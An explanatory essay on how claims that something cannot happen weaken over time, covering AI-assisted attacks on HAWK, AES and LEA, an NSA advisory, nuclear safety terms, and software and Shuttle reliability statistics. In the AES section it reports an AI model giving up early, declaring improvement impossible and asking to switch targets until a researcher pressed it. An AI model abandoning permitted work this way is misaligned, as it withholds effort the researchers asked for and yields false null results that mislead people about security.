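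These failure rates can only go up, because an attack stays known once it has been found. Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* therefore calls them "currently-known-failure rates". The rates come from new designs, many of them experimental, so they are a poor guide to the chance that someone will break AES next year. But they are a reasonable starting point for estimating the risk of a new public-key scheme whose designers say that no attack is known.

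Some claims of this kind fail gradually. Daniel Bernstein's blog post *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to, 2026) describes a lattice scheme from 2010 that used 256 dimensions and supposedly took about 2^150 operations to break. A long series of papers then lowered that estimate by a few bits each, and the scheme's successor now uses far larger lattices. Researchers published two more speedups in late 2025.

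Bernstein mainly criticizes the way people adjust such claims to keep them true. In June 2026, a supporter of the new lattice standard ML-KEM argued that, at the sizes in use, no known attack exploiting one feature of its structure did better than general lattice attacks. Each of those conditions excluded some attack that had already worked on something. Bernstein calls a statement like this "content-free" if its author chose the conditions to exclude every known attack. The supporter's claim was also out of date, because a paper from February 2026 reported saving a few bits by exploiting that feature. Bernstein wants engineers to prepare for attacks that nobody has found yet by encrypting with both an older elliptic-curve scheme and a post-quantum scheme, so that an attacker has to break both.

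### Anthropic's attack on HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for weaknesses in cryptographic schemes that human experts had already examined. One was HAWK, a candidate in a second NIST competition, for digital signatures that resist quantum computers. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

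HAWK's public key describes, roughly, an ordinary grid of points (a lattice) after a secret rotation. Anyone who finds the rotation has the private key. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could speed up the search using a certain kind of symmetry, a way of moving the lattice exactly onto itself. They hadn't established whether anyone could find a suitable symmetry in HAWK's lattice, but Mythos found one.

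Several copies of the model worked on the problem and could exchange messages, read published papers and run calculations. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Two copies started on the key idea. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and after more messages both agreed that the attack was sound. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

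The attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover the key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers provided as a challenge. The attack still takes exponential time, so it remains infeasible against the larger versions intended for real use. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its original security, and short keys were a large part of its appeal. No production system used HAWK, and the attack doesn't work against NIST's other signature candidates.

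The cryptographer Matthew Green considered the attack on HAWK an important result because HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard and now very probably won't. He was also struck that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough application of tools that specialists already had. If he is right, HAWK had no known attack for two years mainly because nobody had combined the known techniques.

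### The attack on seven rounds of AES

The other target was AES, which has probably received more scrutiny than any other cipher. AES-128 repeats the same scrambling step for ten rounds. Cryptographers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has, and the researchers asked Claude to improve on the best of these attacks.

According to Anthropic, Claude ended its early runs by saying that improvement was impossible and that the researchers should pick a different target. In one run, it attributed its lack of results to AES being "the most-studied block cipher in existence".

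A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible, so they don't try, and that they need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its agents' instructions, telling them to look for new ideas, and the agents made some progress on six rounds. The researcher asked why it wasn't attempting seven. Over the next three days, Claude generated several hundred million tokens, and the researcher sent only three substantive messages. In one, the researcher told Claude to stop looking for simple attacks, in another refused its request to switch ciphers, and in the last repeated that the goal was hard findings, not easy ones. None of the messages contained any cryptography.

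After those three days, Claude had the central idea. The best existing attacks prepare an enormous table in advance and then look for matches in it. In one stage, the attacker had to look up each of the 256 possibilities for an unknown value. Claude devised a fingerprint, which it named a Möbius Bridge, that is the same whichever of the 256 values is right, so the attacker can skip the guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with other savings the attack was 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor, a gain of about 8 to 10 bits. This work also cost about $100,000.

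Claude's attack on AES is impractical because the attacker would need 2^105 messages of their own choosing, all encrypted with the victim's key. Collecting them at a trillion messages a second would take more than a trillion years. The attack also does not cover the last three rounds of AES.

Green found this result much less interesting than the one on HAWK. People had been attacking seven-round AES for years, and the new attack was a modest improvement on work from 2013. It still needs about 2^89 operations, so the speedup is only theoretical, and Green wasn't sure how much of it would remain if somebody worked out every detail. Anthropic also found the attack hard to check. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it, although it had taken the model only a week. By contrast, anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the code to see whether it recovers the key.

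Even so, the first few runs on AES may be the most instructive part of the study. The model had read that AES was the most-studied cipher in existence and concluded that more study was pointless, so it hardly tried. If the researcher had stopped there, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that a very strong model had looked for better attacks on AES and found none, and readers would have taken this as evidence that AES is strong. A reputation for being unbreakable discourages the attempts that would test it. The US Army made no serious attempt to break the Venona cables before 1943 for a similar reason.

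Mythos made a far bigger improvement on the best published attack against LEA, a less famous cipher for small, low-power devices, than on the one against AES. The published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages and recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer, although it is still 11 rounds short of the full cipher. Anthropic expects to find more weaknesses in the many ciphers that have received less attention than they deserve. Green similarly argued that public-key systems depend on a handful of convenient mathematical problems, and that too few people have ever worked on these to be certain that no good attacks remain.

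### The NSA's advisory of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA told the operators of classified US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) wrote that these advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". None of the agencies named the systems affected.

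In their own statement three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed". Rogaway's point applies here too. An attack that works in December 2026 would have worked on the same cipher ten years earlier if anybody had known it. The companies also wrote that the weaknesses have nothing to do with Anthropic's lattice papers, published the same week. Many people had assumed the two were connected. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), for example, presented the advisory as following from those papers.

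The belief that the weaknesses affect 256-bit elliptic curves began with Valsorda, who inferred it from the wording of the NSA's advice. The NSA did not mention progress in building quantum computers, so the discovery was presumably an attack that runs on ordinary ones. It told operators to check their systems for a list of algorithms that included every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, two of the larger ones. The list therefore included P-256, the most common of the government-approved curves. It also included a signature method that uses another curve of about the same size, and a family of schemes that mostly work at that size, but not RSA. The NSA was also now willing to accept combining old and new encryption, which it had previously opposed, and this suggested to Valsorda that it was in a hurry.

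The list of algorithms is weaker evidence than it looks, because an official who knew nothing about the discovery could have written it by copying existing policy. The NSA introduced it as a list of algorithms missing from its own approved sets, and P-256 had been missing from those since 2015. The other clues are harder to explain away, and later reports support them. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, drew the same conclusion from the advisory and added that a reliable source had said P-256 was broken. Schneier warned that cryptographers call a cipher broken when it is weaker than it should be, even if nobody can yet read a real message. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays a *New York Times* report whose sources said that Anthropic had known of a weakness in elliptic-curve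 cryptography since at least October and that OpenAI had reproduced it in November. Neither company has named the cipher, so its identity is still an inference, though probably a correct one.

Valsorda also suggested that the threat could be "immediate" without being "widespread" if the attack works but costs so much that only a few organizations can afford it. In that case, the claim that no technique is known has already failed, and users of these curves depend on a claim about cost, whose margin the public doesn't know.

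It is unclear who found the weakness first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and that only people with access to classified information can tell whether the agency already knew. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that it did. In 2015 the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list and kept only larger curves, rated at 192 bits, but continued to accept RSA at 128 bits. It also advised suppliers who hadn't yet switched to elliptic curves not to spend much money on the switch. Wang asks how the agency could be so confident, within weeks of learning about a surprise attack, that the attack would not soon extend to P-384.

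Wang's theory is speculation, and the NSA gave a different reason at the time: quantum computers would make elliptic curves a poor long-term choice. Wang objects that quantum computers threaten RSA as well, but the NSA might have expected everyone to replace both systems and wanted to spare its suppliers from switching twice. The history of DES makes Wang's theory believable, but not likely. Outsiders in 1988 could have had the same suspicions about the S-boxes, and they would have learned only a few years later that IBM and the NSA really had been hiding something.

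### What long survival is evidence of

The advisory surprised Schneier. The post-quantum algorithms are newer and much less studied than the ones they replace, so one might expect AI systems to find more flaws in them. Schneier concluded that the NSA must know something specific about elliptic curves, since a known weakness there would outweigh a general suspicion of newer algorithms.

The general suspicion still needs examining, because it treats age as a measure of safety. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes that mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years, and that the NSA still accepts RSA. He takes this as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. It may be, but the 350 years add little evidence. For most of that time nobody had a computer or a practical reason to factor a 600-digit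 number. People acquired a reason in 1977, and the best estimate of the difficulty then fell by fifteen orders of magnitude in about a year.

Surviving an attempt is evidence against the flaws that the attempt would have found. Suppose there is an even chance that a new cipher has a serious flaw, and that a review would find the flaw nine times out of ten. If the review finds nothing, the chance that there is a flaw falls from 50% to about 9%:

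(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09.

If the review was superficial and would have found the flaw only one time in five, the chance that a flaw exists falls only to 44%. The calculation doesn't include the length of the review, so sixty years in Bramah's window could easily be weaker evidence that a lock can't be picked than one good week of failed attempts by Hobbs.

The assurance a review gives also depends on the kind of reviewer. The flaws that remain after twenty years of work by human experts are the ones that human experts are bad at finding, perhaps because the necessary theorem is in another field, as with SIKE, or because combining the known tools is tedious. A long record of withstanding human review therefore gives much less assurance against a new kind of searcher. HAWK survived two years of review by people and 60 hours of review by a new kind of searcher.

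By that standard, the post-quantum algorithms are more trustworthy than their age suggests. Anthropic's models have attacked the lattice problems behind them, and the best published result needs far more computing power than anyone will ever have. Valsorda found this reassuring because it showed that the labs had examined the new standards and found nothing stronger. A few months of serious work by the strongest available searcher can be better evidence than decades of occasional attention, provided the searcher really tried and its owners publish what it finds.

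The last condition is becoming harder to rely on. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their December findings. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has stopped the labs' cryptography research and proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" for the agency at new findings. Under such rules, a year without published attacks on a cipher would be weak evidence that nobody had found one. If Valsorda's inference is right, an AI model found a weakness in P-256, which became a US government standard in 2000, and a month later there was still no public record of any weakness.

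## Claims that an event is too rare to matter

When a "cannot" claim is based on judged frequency, as with the thief who gets ten guesses at a six-digit code, it means that the event is possible but rare. Whether an event is too rare to matter depends on how bad it would be and how many chances it has to happen. If a fault brings down an aircraft once in every billion flight hours, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year will have about one such crash a century on average.

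### "Practically eliminated"

Nuclear regulators use the term "practically eliminated" both for accidents that are impossible and for accidents that are only very rare. In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency published a guide for designers of new nuclear power plants, who have to show that they have practically eliminated certain sequences of events. These sequences would release a large amount of radioactive material, or release it too early to protect people nearby, and no reasonable measure could bring them under control. The designer must show either that the sequence is physically impossible or, "with a high level of confidence", that it is extremely unlikely.

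To claim physical impossibility, the designer has to show that the laws of nature rule out the sequence, given how the reactor is built. The argument can't depend on active components, such as pumps, or on anything an operator does, so few sequences qualify. *Safety of new NPP designs* (2013), by WENRA, the association of Western European nuclear regulators, gives the simple example of a load that can't fall ten meters because the crane can lift it only five.

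A designer who claims that an accident is extremely unlikely bases the claim on engineering evidence and calculations of how the accident would unfold, and uses probabilities only as support. For example, to show that a reactor vessel is extremely unlikely to burst, the manufacturer has to choose a suitable metal, make the vessel as free of defects as possible, and know how cracks would grow in it. The plant's operator then has to keep inspecting it. Meeting a numerical target is never enough, so a designer who calculates that the core will almost never melt must still protect the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, against a molten core.

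The same accident can be physically impossible in one reactor and only unlikely in another. If a core melts while the reactor is at high pressure, molten fuel may spray into the containment. In a pressurized heavy water reactor, the tubes that hold the fuel burst as it overheats, which releases the pressure before much of the core has melted. The IAEA therefore cites this reactor as a case where the accident is physically impossible. In the more common pressurized water reactor, operators release the pressure with equipment installed for that purpose. The accident is extremely unlikely at best, because the equipment or the operators could fail.

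The IAEA prefers designers to show that an accident is physically impossible where they can, because, according to WENRA, this leaves less uncertainty. A claim that an accident is extremely unlikely depends on estimates that may be wrong and equipment that may deteriorate, so the designer also has to show that the protection will last as long as the plant. A reader told only that an accident has been "practically eliminated" can't tell whether it is physically impossible or whether preventing it depends on, for example, someone opening a valve in time.

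### What a clean record shows

Suppose that an event has the same unknown probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians find a 95% upper bound on p by asking how large p could be and still give a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate could easily be 1 in 200, since a system with that failure rate would still pass all 300 trials 22% of the time. The same arithmetic applies when an AI model fails at every attempt in a test.

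The bound is valid only if the trials resemble real use. In 1994, Intel's Pentium chip turned out to give slightly wrong answers to about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the error once every 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, estimated once every 24 days, because it assumed that users did far more divisions, with numbers more likely to trigger the error.

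In civil aviation, some equipment must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 10^9 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still need 340 years. Strictly, the test would also have to restart after every design change.

### Why testing falls short for software

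Software fails when an input exposes a design mistake, not because it wears out. Such inputs arrive unpredictably, so failures can still have a rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long engineers would have to test a system that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with ten thousand. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

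Butler and Finelli also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on an input had dropped from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended the trends for six such programs to the required reliability. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

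Testing tends to find the most troublesome bugs first, so the ones that remain rarely cause errors, and removing each one improves the program less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and have the computer use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. But programmers make similar mistakes, and an input that is difficult for one team is often difficult for the others. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of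 a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

If the versions' failures aren't independent, the three-version system's chance of failing could be anything from zero to about 1% an hour. Testing can't realistically settle the matter, because versions that fail together once in ten million hours would probably run for a century without doing so. Their owners might then conclude that the failures were independent.

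Butler and Finelli found one theoretical exception. If a system handles only one input a month, and a tester can simulate each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. This doesn't help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

### Design evidence and prior belief

Engineers can know more about a program than its test results. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with what somebody believed beforehand, to calculate how much this extra knowledge would have to contribute. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that a program runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

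t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand hours of operation without failure justify only even odds that a system will get through the next thousand. If someone wants even odds that it will last a million hours but tests it for only a thousand, nearly all of their confidence has to come from what they believed before the test.

Believing that a system will almost never fail can be reasonable. Engineers rightly trust a simple design, or one that differs only slightly from a proven predecessor, more than a complicated new one. They can also build a bridge to carry far more than its expected load, but software has no clear equivalent of extra strength. A development method's good record is weaker evidence than it seems. If all n projects using a method have produced reliable enough products, and the observer had no earlier opinion of the method, the chance that the next project will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2).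 After ten successes, there is still about an 8% chance that the next product won't be reliable enough, which is far from the assurance that a requirement of 10^-9 calls for.

Mathematical proof could in principle do better, but a proof about software covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no such problem yet. When they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), proof tools had improved, but nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

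Cheaper computing had also made far more testing possible. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system that would fail at most once in 10^9 demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for a reactor twenty years earlier. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take three billion simulated demands without a failure. If each takes a tenth of a second, a thousand computers could run them in three and a half days. The main doubts would then be whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers can be trusted.

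The 2011 article also separates the chance that a program has no faults from the rate at which a faulty program fails. Careful design and proof are evidence that a program has no faults. The difference matters for systems that run for a long time. If engineers are justifiably 99% sure that a program contains no fault that could crash an aircraft, its chance of causing a crash is at most 1%, however long it flies. A program with a known failure rate of 10^-9 an hour meets the aviation target but has about a 10% chance of failing at some point in 100 million hours.

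Littlewood and Strigini reject two conclusions that others have drawn from the fact that nobody can verify failure probabilities for software. Some safety engineers want to stop using these probabilities, and others have defended certifying aircraft software by its development process. Engineers who disagree about which process is safer are disagreeing about how often its products will fail, so they can't avoid probability. If the calculation shows little reason for confidence in a system before it enters service, the people who have to approve it need to know that.

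### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers estimated a very low chance of losing a space shuttle, but had too few flights to test the estimate. In an appendix to the report of the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. Feynman pointed out that at management's rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

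The history of similar rockets supported the engineers. About 1 in 25 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 might be reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100.

The shuttle's record couldn't settle the question. Before Challenger's last launch, it had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which puts an upper bound of about 12% on the chance of losing one on any flight. That record had a 79% chance of occurring if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were, so it was only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate.

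On several space shuttle flights before Challenger was destroyed by a failed seal, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. NASA managers took the shuttles' safe return from those flights as a reason to accept the erosion. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

A second shuttle, Columbia, broke up in 2003. When the program ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. At a constant rate of 1 in 100, the chance of two or more losses in that many flights is about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it is about one in a million. NASA made changes after each accident, so the rate wasn't really constant, but that can't explain such a large difference.

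### When the argument is wrong

A very low estimate usually comes from an argument rather than a count, and the argument may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the consequence in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound, meaning that its theory, its model and its calculations are all adequate. Then

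P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety argument estimates only P(X | A), the probability of disaster (X) if the argument is sound (A). Suppose this estimate is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility that the argument is unsound then adds 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6 to the total probability of disaster, which is a thousand times the original estimate.

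| P(X given A) | P(not A) | P(X given not A) | P(X) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^-9 | 10^-3 | 10^-3 | about 10^-6 |
| 10^-12 | 10^-3 | 10^-3 | about 10^-6 |
| 10^-9 | 10^-2 | 10^-3 | about 10^-5 |
| 10^-9 | 10^-3 | 10^-6 | about 2 × 10^-9 |

Making the original estimate a thousand times smaller, as in the second row, achieves almost nothing. Having somebody check the argument, or finding another that doesn't share its assumptions, would be more useful.

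The last row shows that the formula doesn't make every small estimate worthless. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, and people often have other reasons to think a disaster unlikely. If those reasons are good enough, the total stays small. But the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is the hardest number to estimate. As Littlewood and Strigini wrote about software proofs, someone who discovers that a proof is wrong learns nothing about the true failure rate, which could be very high or very low.

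For the shuttle, the engineers supplied a figure to use if the managers were wrong. Someone who was 90% sure of the managers' 1 in 100,000, and otherwise believed the engineers' 1 in 100, should have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000:

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001.

That is a hundred times the managers' figure, from somebody who mostly agreed with them.

An argument can also fail even when its arithmetic is correct. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb, would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, so repeating the calculation more carefully would have given the same wrong answer. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

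Earthquakes and tsunamis have sometimes exceeded the level that a nuclear plant's designers considered, and records are often too short to show how frequently a very large one occurs. In such cases, the IAEA advises designers to add an adequate margin to the hazard they planned for, rather than assign a frequency to a larger one. Designers can choose a margin without knowing that frequency, although the margin can still be too small.

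### Accidents and attackers

The Pentium division error was rare for people who weren't looking for it, but anyone who divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 on a faulty chip got 1.33374 instead of 1.33382 every time. An accident rate is an average that weights each case by how often it comes up, whereas an attacker can choose the worst case they can find and bring about. If a program mishandles one input in a billion, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds such an input can send it a thousand times a day.

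For decades, reactor designers allowed for accidental aircraft crashes, but according to WENRA they generally considered only small or military aircraft because the estimated frequency of other crashes was so low. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators began to consider deliberate airliner crashes. WENRA now expects new reactors to survive such a crash without the core melting, regardless of what airports do to prevent one. The earlier estimates may have been accurate, but they covered only accidental crashes.

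Attackers also invalidate calculations that multiply small probabilities together. If two pumps each fail once in a thousand demands, for unrelated reasons, both fail on the same demand once in a million. But a saboteur who can reach both pumps can disable them both.

For these reasons, a finding that an accident is extremely unlikely gives little assurance against sabotage. WENRA's *Practical Elimination Applied to New NPP designs* covers only nuclear safety, not security. A finding that an accident is physically impossible gives more assurance. The crane can't drop a load ten meters no matter who operates it, although a saboteur might bring a taller crane.

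Records of past attacks are a better guide to future attacks than records of accidents are, and insurers use them to price burglary insurance. But burglars change their methods when locks improve or new tools appear, so the burglary rate can shift quickly.

Some events stay rare even when an attacker tries to cause them, because the defender controls the randomness. If the laptop's owner picked the six-digit code at random, every code is equally likely, so no set of ten guesses is better than any other. If the owner used a birthday, a thief who looks it up may need only one guess.

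## How each kind of claim weakens with time

The thief who copied the encrypted file can wait. Whether the owner's "cannot" claim still holds in ten or thirty years depends on the reason behind it, and a simple model of each kind of reason gives a rough idea of how fast the claim weakens. Most of the inputs below are illustrative, so how the results change matters more than their exact values.

### Law or proof

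A theorem doesn't weaken with age. If someone is 99% sure that a one-time pad meets the premises of Shannon's proof, and nothing happens to the pad afterward, they should be just as sure in fifty years. The remaining 1% of doubt is about something already true or false, such as whether the factory printed a second copy of the pages.

A claim can weaken with time when people have to keep one of its premises true. Shannon's proof stays valid, but it requires the key to stay secret, so somebody has to guard or burn every copy of the pad. If a surviving copy has a 1% chance of leaking each year, the chance that it is still secret after fifty years is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

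Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to make mistakes in proofs about software much rarer, but not to fix a mismatch between the formal description and the real system. That mismatch can grow because engineers keep changing the system after the proof is finished.

### Cost

If an attacker's budget doubles every d years, a margin of m bits shrinks by one bit every d years and lasts m × d years. With d = 1.5, a 20-bit margin lasts 30 years.

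Cryptographers have used this model to choose key lengths. In *Key Lengths*, a handbook chapter written in 2004, Lenstra assumes that the cost of any fixed attack halves every 18 months. He measures cost in dollar-days, the price of the machine multiplied by the days it runs. According to a 1980 estimate, a $50 million machine could find a DES key in two days, which is 100 million dollar-days. A 1993 design needed about 150,000 dollar-days. The cost therefore halved 9.4 times in 13 years, or once every 17 months.

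Lenstra defines adequate protection as what DES offered in 1982, with its 56-bit key. A system with a strength of λ bits then offers adequate protection until the year

1982 + 1.5 × (λ − 56).

The formula gives 2018 for 80 bits and 2090 for 128 bits, though Lenstra thought that applying it beyond about 2050 was far-fetched.

The right value of d depends on the attacker. *Key Lengths* accounts only for computing getting cheaper, but *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, a set of slides from 1999, also assumes that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a doubling time of nine months for the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. That doubling time applies to an attacker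 who can always buy the same share of the world's new chips.

| What grows | d in years | Life of a 20-bit margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing per dollar, as Lenstra assumed | 1.5 | 30 years |
| The same, with budgets doubling every ten years | 1.3 | 26 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.7 | 34 years |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 0.75 | 15 years |

Chipmakers don't design AI chips for testing keys, so the last two rows are only a rough guide. Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar barely improved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

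All these lifetimes depend on nobody finding a better attack. Lenstra pointed out that Moore's law may be self-fulfilling, because chipmakers plan around it, and that nothing similar controls the rate of progress in codebreaking. *Key Lengths* assumes that codebreakers will keep improving at their past rate. It lists the hash function SHA-1 at 80 bits and calls it reasonable to expect that figure to hold for the foreseeable future. In February 2005, a team led by Xiaoyun Wang announced a way to find SHA-1 collisions in about 2^69 steps. With 69 instead of 80, Lenstra's formula moves the end of adequate protection from 2018 to 2001.

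The attack on HAWK-256 cut the work required by 26 bits, as much as 39 years of falling computing prices would at Lenstra's rate. A discovery of the same size would wipe out a 20-bit margin at once and leave the attacker with 64 times the budget needed. It would reduce a 40-bit margin to 14 bits, which would last another 21 years at the same rate.

### No known technique

A claim that nobody knows a technique has no shrinking margin to track. Instead, a model has to use the effort people have already spent without success, E, to estimate the probability that the claim will survive some further effort, e.

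An essay by Cotton-Barratt models problems whose difficulty people can't estimate even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor. In this model, a problem has a fixed difficulty D, and people solve it when their total effort reaches D. Someone who has no idea how large D is should start with a *scale-free* prior, meaning initial probabilities that don't favor any particular size.

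For that person, the chance that a claim survives can depend only on the factor by which total effort grows. Call the factor r and the chance g(r). Effort that grows sixfold first doubles and then triples, so

g(6) = g(2) × g(3).

The same must hold for any two factors, and the only decreasing functions with this property are g(r) = 1/r^α, where α is positive.

To choose α, it helps to ask how likely a claim is to survive a doubling of effort. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, describes an argument by the physicist Richard Gott that can be adapted to this. Someone who comes across a thing at a random point in its life is as likely to be in the first half as in the second. There is therefore an even chance that it will last as long again. This makes g(2) = 1/2, so α = 1. Since r = (E + e)/E,

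chance of surviving = E / (E + e).

Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a program that has run without failure is the same, with hours in place of effort.

Suppose people have looked for an attack on a cipher for 20 years at a steady pace. The chance that they won't find one in the next year is 20/21, or 95%. If they start searching 100 times faster, the next year adds 100 years' worth of effort at the old pace, and the chance falls to 20/120, or 17%. The claim that no attack is known has an even chance of becoming false within 20 more years at the old pace, or within 73 days at the new one.

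If the cipher survives that intense year, E rises from 20 to 120. Its chance of surviving another year is then 55% at the fast pace and over 99% at the old pace.

The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. Ord stresses that age can be evidence of robustness without causing it. A radioactive isotope with an unknown half-life doesn't become more stable while somebody watches it, but the observer gradually learns that the half-life is probably long. Similarly, twenty years of failed attacks on a published cipher give people more reason to believe it is hard to break, without changing the cipher itself.

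### Effort and calendar time

Years are a good measure of effort only while the pace of work is steady. HAWK had survived two years of review before Anthropic's model spent 60 hours on it, so the formula, applied to calendar time, would have given it a 99.7% chance of lasting those 60 hours. But the model did far more relevant work in that time than an average 60 hours of the earlier review had involved.

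No single unit is the correct replacement for the year. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report that forecasts when people will build human-level AI, considers the time spent trying, the number of researchers and the amount of computing. These can give very different answers. If a scheme is 20 years old and the total computing spent attacking it doubles every year, the last year accounts for one-twentieth of the time but half of the computing.

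Steady growth in effort can cancel the benefit of age. If total effort doubles every five years, r is always 2 over the next five years, so a claim has a one-half chance of surviving them whether it is five or fifty years old.

### Testing the formula

The 17% figure depends heavily on the prior. When Cotton-Barratt's essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a reader asked why difficulty should follow this distribution and whether any set of solved problems supported it.

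In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal reports how long conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia had stayed open, using data collected by researchers at AI Impacts. The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which means that an old conjecture was about as likely to be resolved in the next year as a new one. The scale-free formula predicts that older conjectures should be less likely to be resolved. Growing effort could explain the difference, but with α = 1 total effort would have to double only once every 117 years, and mathematics has surely grown faster than that, so a smaller α would fit better. Bergal also notes that the sample is biased, because people may remember conjectures for being especially hard or for having been solved.

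The table compares several priors for a claim that has survived 20 years of steady effort. Ord describes ways to arrive at each of the three values of α. The fourth row uses a simpler model from Cotton-Barratt, in which every doubling of effort has the same chance of success up to a maximum difficulty, set here at a million times the effort so far.

| Prior | Survives a year at the old pace | Survives a year at 100 times the pace |
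| --- | --- | --- |
| α = 1/2 | 98% | 41% |
| α = 1 | 95% | 17% |
| α = 2 | 91% | 3% |
| Equal chance per doubling, with a maximum | 99.6% | 87% |
| Constant rate, half-life of 117 years of old-pace effort | 99.4% | 55% |
| Even chance that no attack exists, otherwise α = 1 | 98% | 58% |

In every row, the faster pace makes failure within the year more than ten times as likely, though 17% is not a reliable estimate of the probability that a real cipher will survive.

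The last row deals with the possibility that there is nothing to find. Cotton-Barratt notes that the scale-free model treats every problem as solvable, though some aren't. Let q be the probability, given everything known today, that no practical attack exists. Then

chance of surviving = q + (1 − q) × E / (E + e).

The chance never falls below q, however much effort people add. With q = 0.5, a cipher that survives the intense year has an 86% chance of having no practical attack. But q is hard to choose, because no theorem gives its value for public-key systems.

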